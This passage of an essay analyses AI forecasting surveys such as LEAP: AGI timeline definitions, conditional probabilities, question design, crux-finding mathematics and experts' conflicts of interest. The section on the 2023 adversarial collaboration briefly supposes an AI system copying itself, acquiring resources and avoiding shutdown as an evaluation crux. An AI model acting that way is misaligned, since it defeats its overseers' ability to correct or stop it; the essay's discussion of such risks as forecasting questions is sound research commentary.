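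LEAP also repeats questions, which shows whether panellists' answers converge after months of seeing the same evidence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9.

| Group | Average, summer 2025 | Average, spring 2026 |
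|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Among individual experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

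### What "AGI by 2050" means

The eighth LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

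The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The institute then asked when this would happen, if it happens at all. The median expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle estimate of 2047.

The announcement's heading summarises this as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, leaving out the condition. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

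| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert therefore seems to think it slightly more likely than not that AGI will *not* have arrived by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2058. (The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

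A footnote in the announcement defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is harder to meet than the definition in the text in one respect, because the system has to beat the best person rather than someone at the 90th percentile. It is easier in others, because it sets no limit on cost and allows the system to fail at whole occupations. It also doesn't mention the panel's agreement. The announcement doesn't explain the difference, but the footnote is probably a loose summary or left over from an earlier draft, because the text sets out the criteria in much more detail.

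Both definitions are considerably stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An expert who answered 2050 could still expect AI to meet the charter's definition much sooner. The survey also closed almost four months before Astra's release, so its results don't include the panel's reaction to that model.

### Questions that a vote will settle

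People will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether AI progress has been rapid, so a forecast of "rapid progress" may never be settled. LEAP avoids this problem by asking forecasters what its panellists will say in 2030. The institute can easily count those votes, so it can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. But the forecasts then reflect beliefs about the panel as well as about AI progress.

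In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's November 2025 report mistakenly presented this expected share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

For example, one forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose "rapid" wrongly if it doesn't, so on average she expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the panel to choose "rapid". Another forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance, but expects only 50% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens. He expects the same 10% to choose "rapid" wrongly if it doesn't, so his average is also 26%.

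The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared errors, which reward the average, so the first forecaster should say 26%. Absolute errors would reward the median, so she should then say 10%, because she thinks the share is 10% in four cases out of five. Many panellists probably ignored all this and gave their own probability of rapid progress.

After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* in late 2025. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't show what the experts believed about progress itself, because the survey didn't include that question.

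The slow scenario, which also caused a dispute, described AI that could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was already close to AGI and objected that people who expected less had no suitable option. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Respondents can thus disagree about whether the same paragraph describes current AI or something close to AGI.

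The AGI question from 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree. The answer still combines a belief about whether AGI will arrive with a belief about how the panel will vote. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100 might expect the panel to recognise it 85% of the time if it has arrived and to declare it wrongly 35% of the time if it hasn't. Their answer should then be 80% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%). At launch, the institute planned to run LEAP for three years, so for dates such as 2050 the vote is hypothetical unless somebody reconvenes the panel.

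Summaries can distort careful forecasts too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post about its fifth survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services and the question was when AI would beat them.

### Progress or its consequences

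Two people may expect different things from AI because they disagree about how capable it will become, or about what capable AI will do. An elicitation can separate these disagreements by asking each person how likely each of several scenarios is and what they forecast under each one.

Suppose two economists forecast the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Share if progress is slow | Share if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
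|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 60% | 59% | 55% | 56.6% |
| Second economist | 20% | 60% | 59% | 59.8% |

They are 3.2 points apart. Their different views on progress account for one point of this, which is the difference in their probabilities of rapid progress (40 points) multiplied by its average effect (a fall of 2.5 points). The other 2.2 points come from their different views of what each scenario would do to the labour market, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they learned how fast AI was going to improve.

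Ezra Karger and colleagues used this approach in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026), surveying economists, people working in the AI industry and AI policy, superforecasters and members of the public, and breaking down the variation in their forecasts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' figures for the labour force, which included 62.6% of adults in 2025.

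| AI progress | Median forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

The forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by only 4.2 percentage points, but within the rapid scenario the 10th to 90th percentile range spans 15.5 points, from 45.5% to 61.0%. So even a correct forecast of AI progress would leave economists very unsure about its effect on work. The range reflects each economist's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between them, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone.

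LEAP has since asked similar conditional questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The assumed pace of progress hardly affects some other answers. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most forecasts of average life satisfaction in 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6 out of 10 regardless of the pace.

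*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about the effects those abilities would have.

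Forecasts of AI progress bear directly on how close AI is to general intelligence, while forecasts of its effects do not, but people often infer one from the other. An economist who doubts that AI will change the labour market much may seem to doubt that AGI is near, although she may expect very capable AI and slow adoption.

Some researchers have used the older protocols for narrower questions about consequences. SaferAI, a French research organisation, broke cyberattacks into steps and ran a Delphi study in which experts estimated how a model with a given score on hacking benchmarks would change factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. The experts had to judge what a benchmark score means in practice, which is also what people disagree about with Astra. The question is much easier for hacking because there are already records of real attacks.

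### Eight weeks of argument

LEAP's panellists answer separately. In an earlier project, a 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, discussed the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 2100.

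| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Over eight weeks, the gap between the worried group's median estimate and the sceptics' shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics' at the end.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main issue. The best one they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

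These numbers don't transfer to disagreements about how close AGI is, because an estimate of existential risk also depends on other judgements, such as whether people could control a superhuman system and whether it would try to harm them. Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 and still differ by a factor of 200 on the risk. People who argued only about how close AGI is might do better, since new models provide relevant evidence every few months.

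The difficulty of finding useful cruxes probably does carry over. In both disputes, people disagree about what will happen over decades, but a crux is only useful if it is settled within a few years. There is also a mathematical reason why many plausible cruxes are of little use.

### When a crux can narrow a gap

Suppose a person thinks a crux will be answered "yes" with probability c. She would give the main claim probability a after a "yes" and b after a "no". To be consistent, her current probability P has to be the weighted average of the two:

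P = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Now take two people who give the crux the *same* probability c. After a "yes" the gap between them will be a₁ − a₂, and after a "no" it will be b₁ − b₂. The gap they should expect is

c × (a₁ − a₂) + (1 − c) × (b₁ − b₂) = P₁ − P₂

which is exactly the gap they already have. One answer can bring them closer only if the other would drive them further apart, and on average the two effects cancel. (If an answer could make them swap sides, the expected size of the gap might even grow.)

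Suppose an optimist gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. The crux is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI will design an evaluation of other models that METR's staff consider useful. No AI had done this by November 2026.

| | Chance of "yes" | AGI estimate now | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same odds on the crux** | | | | |
| Optimist | 50% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
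| Sceptic | 50% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Gap | | 50 points | 65 points | 35 points |
| **Different odds on the crux** | | | | |
| Optimist | 75% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Sceptic | 25% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Gap | | 50 points | 45 points | 25 points |

In the upper half of the table, the crux matters a lot to the optimist, but the expected gap stays at 50, the average of 65 and 35. In the lower half, either answer narrows the gap. The optimist expects it to fall to 40 points, and the sceptic expects 30.

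Each person expects the answer to the crux to support their own view and move the other's forecast closer to theirs. The narrowing each expects is therefore the difference between their probabilities for the crux multiplied by how far the answer would move the other person. The optimist expects a narrowing of 10 points (50% × the sceptic's 20-point shift), and the sceptic expects 20 (50% × the optimist's 40-point shift).

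For a question to be a good crux, people must therefore disagree about the outcome as well as care about it. Such questions are hard to find for events in the near future, because people with very different long-term views often expect much the same next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey of such short-term forecasts. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, who were slightly but not significantly more accurate. If the two groups had given very different probabilities to the events of 2025, one of them should have done much worse.

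### What a panel on AGI would lack

#### Good seed questions

LEAP's short-term questions could serve as seed questions for Cooke's weights as they come due. The first results suggest that most of the panel expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist, with what happened:

- The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.
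- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They reached $100 billion by July.
- In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of them.

But forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

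These results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the questions depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd says his own forecasts were often halfway between the faster and the slower trend. Anyone who expected the faster trend would have done well on mathematics, programming and revenue together, just as one surprise can affect many answers about terrorism in a single year. Guessing that trend correctly also doesn't show that someone knows when AI will do 90% of the work of every office job.

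Older forecasts also give little basis for trusting one group of experts over another. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025.

#### A target that stays still

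AI can change while a survey is open, whereas an ice sheet changes slowly enough for a panel to meet twice in two years and discuss much the same thing. When the eighth LEAP survey began on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. People who answered in the last few days therefore had evidence that was unavailable to those who answered in the first week.

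The same survey asked when the figure would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Starting from three hours in spring 2026, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the older trend's pace of doubling every seven months. An average of expert opinion can therefore be out of date within months, and a median of 2050 for AGI may also be out of date.

Organisers can at least keep the definition of AGI fixed. LEAP's AGI question compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise when people get better at their jobs by using AI. Keeping the same benchmark is harder, because a question about FrontierMath is of little use to forecasters once models get nearly everything right.

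#### Experts without a stake

Many AI experts work for the companies that sell AI, whereas glaciologists have no financial stake in ice sheets. At launch, 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

LEAP found little difference between professions, which is somewhat reassuring, but most of its industry group works outside the leading AI companies. The survey of Anthropic's staff shows how large the difference can be inside one of those companies. It doesn't show whether the staff are biased, better informed or both. They use unreleased models, but they are also likely to have joined because they believed in rapid progress.

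Excluding AI company employees from a panel on AI would remove much of the relevant knowledge, but including them without comment would make the panel's average depend on how many the organisers happened to recruit. The panel could ask experts to disclose their interests, as SHELF does, and publish company employees' answers separately so that readers could see how much those answers affect the result.
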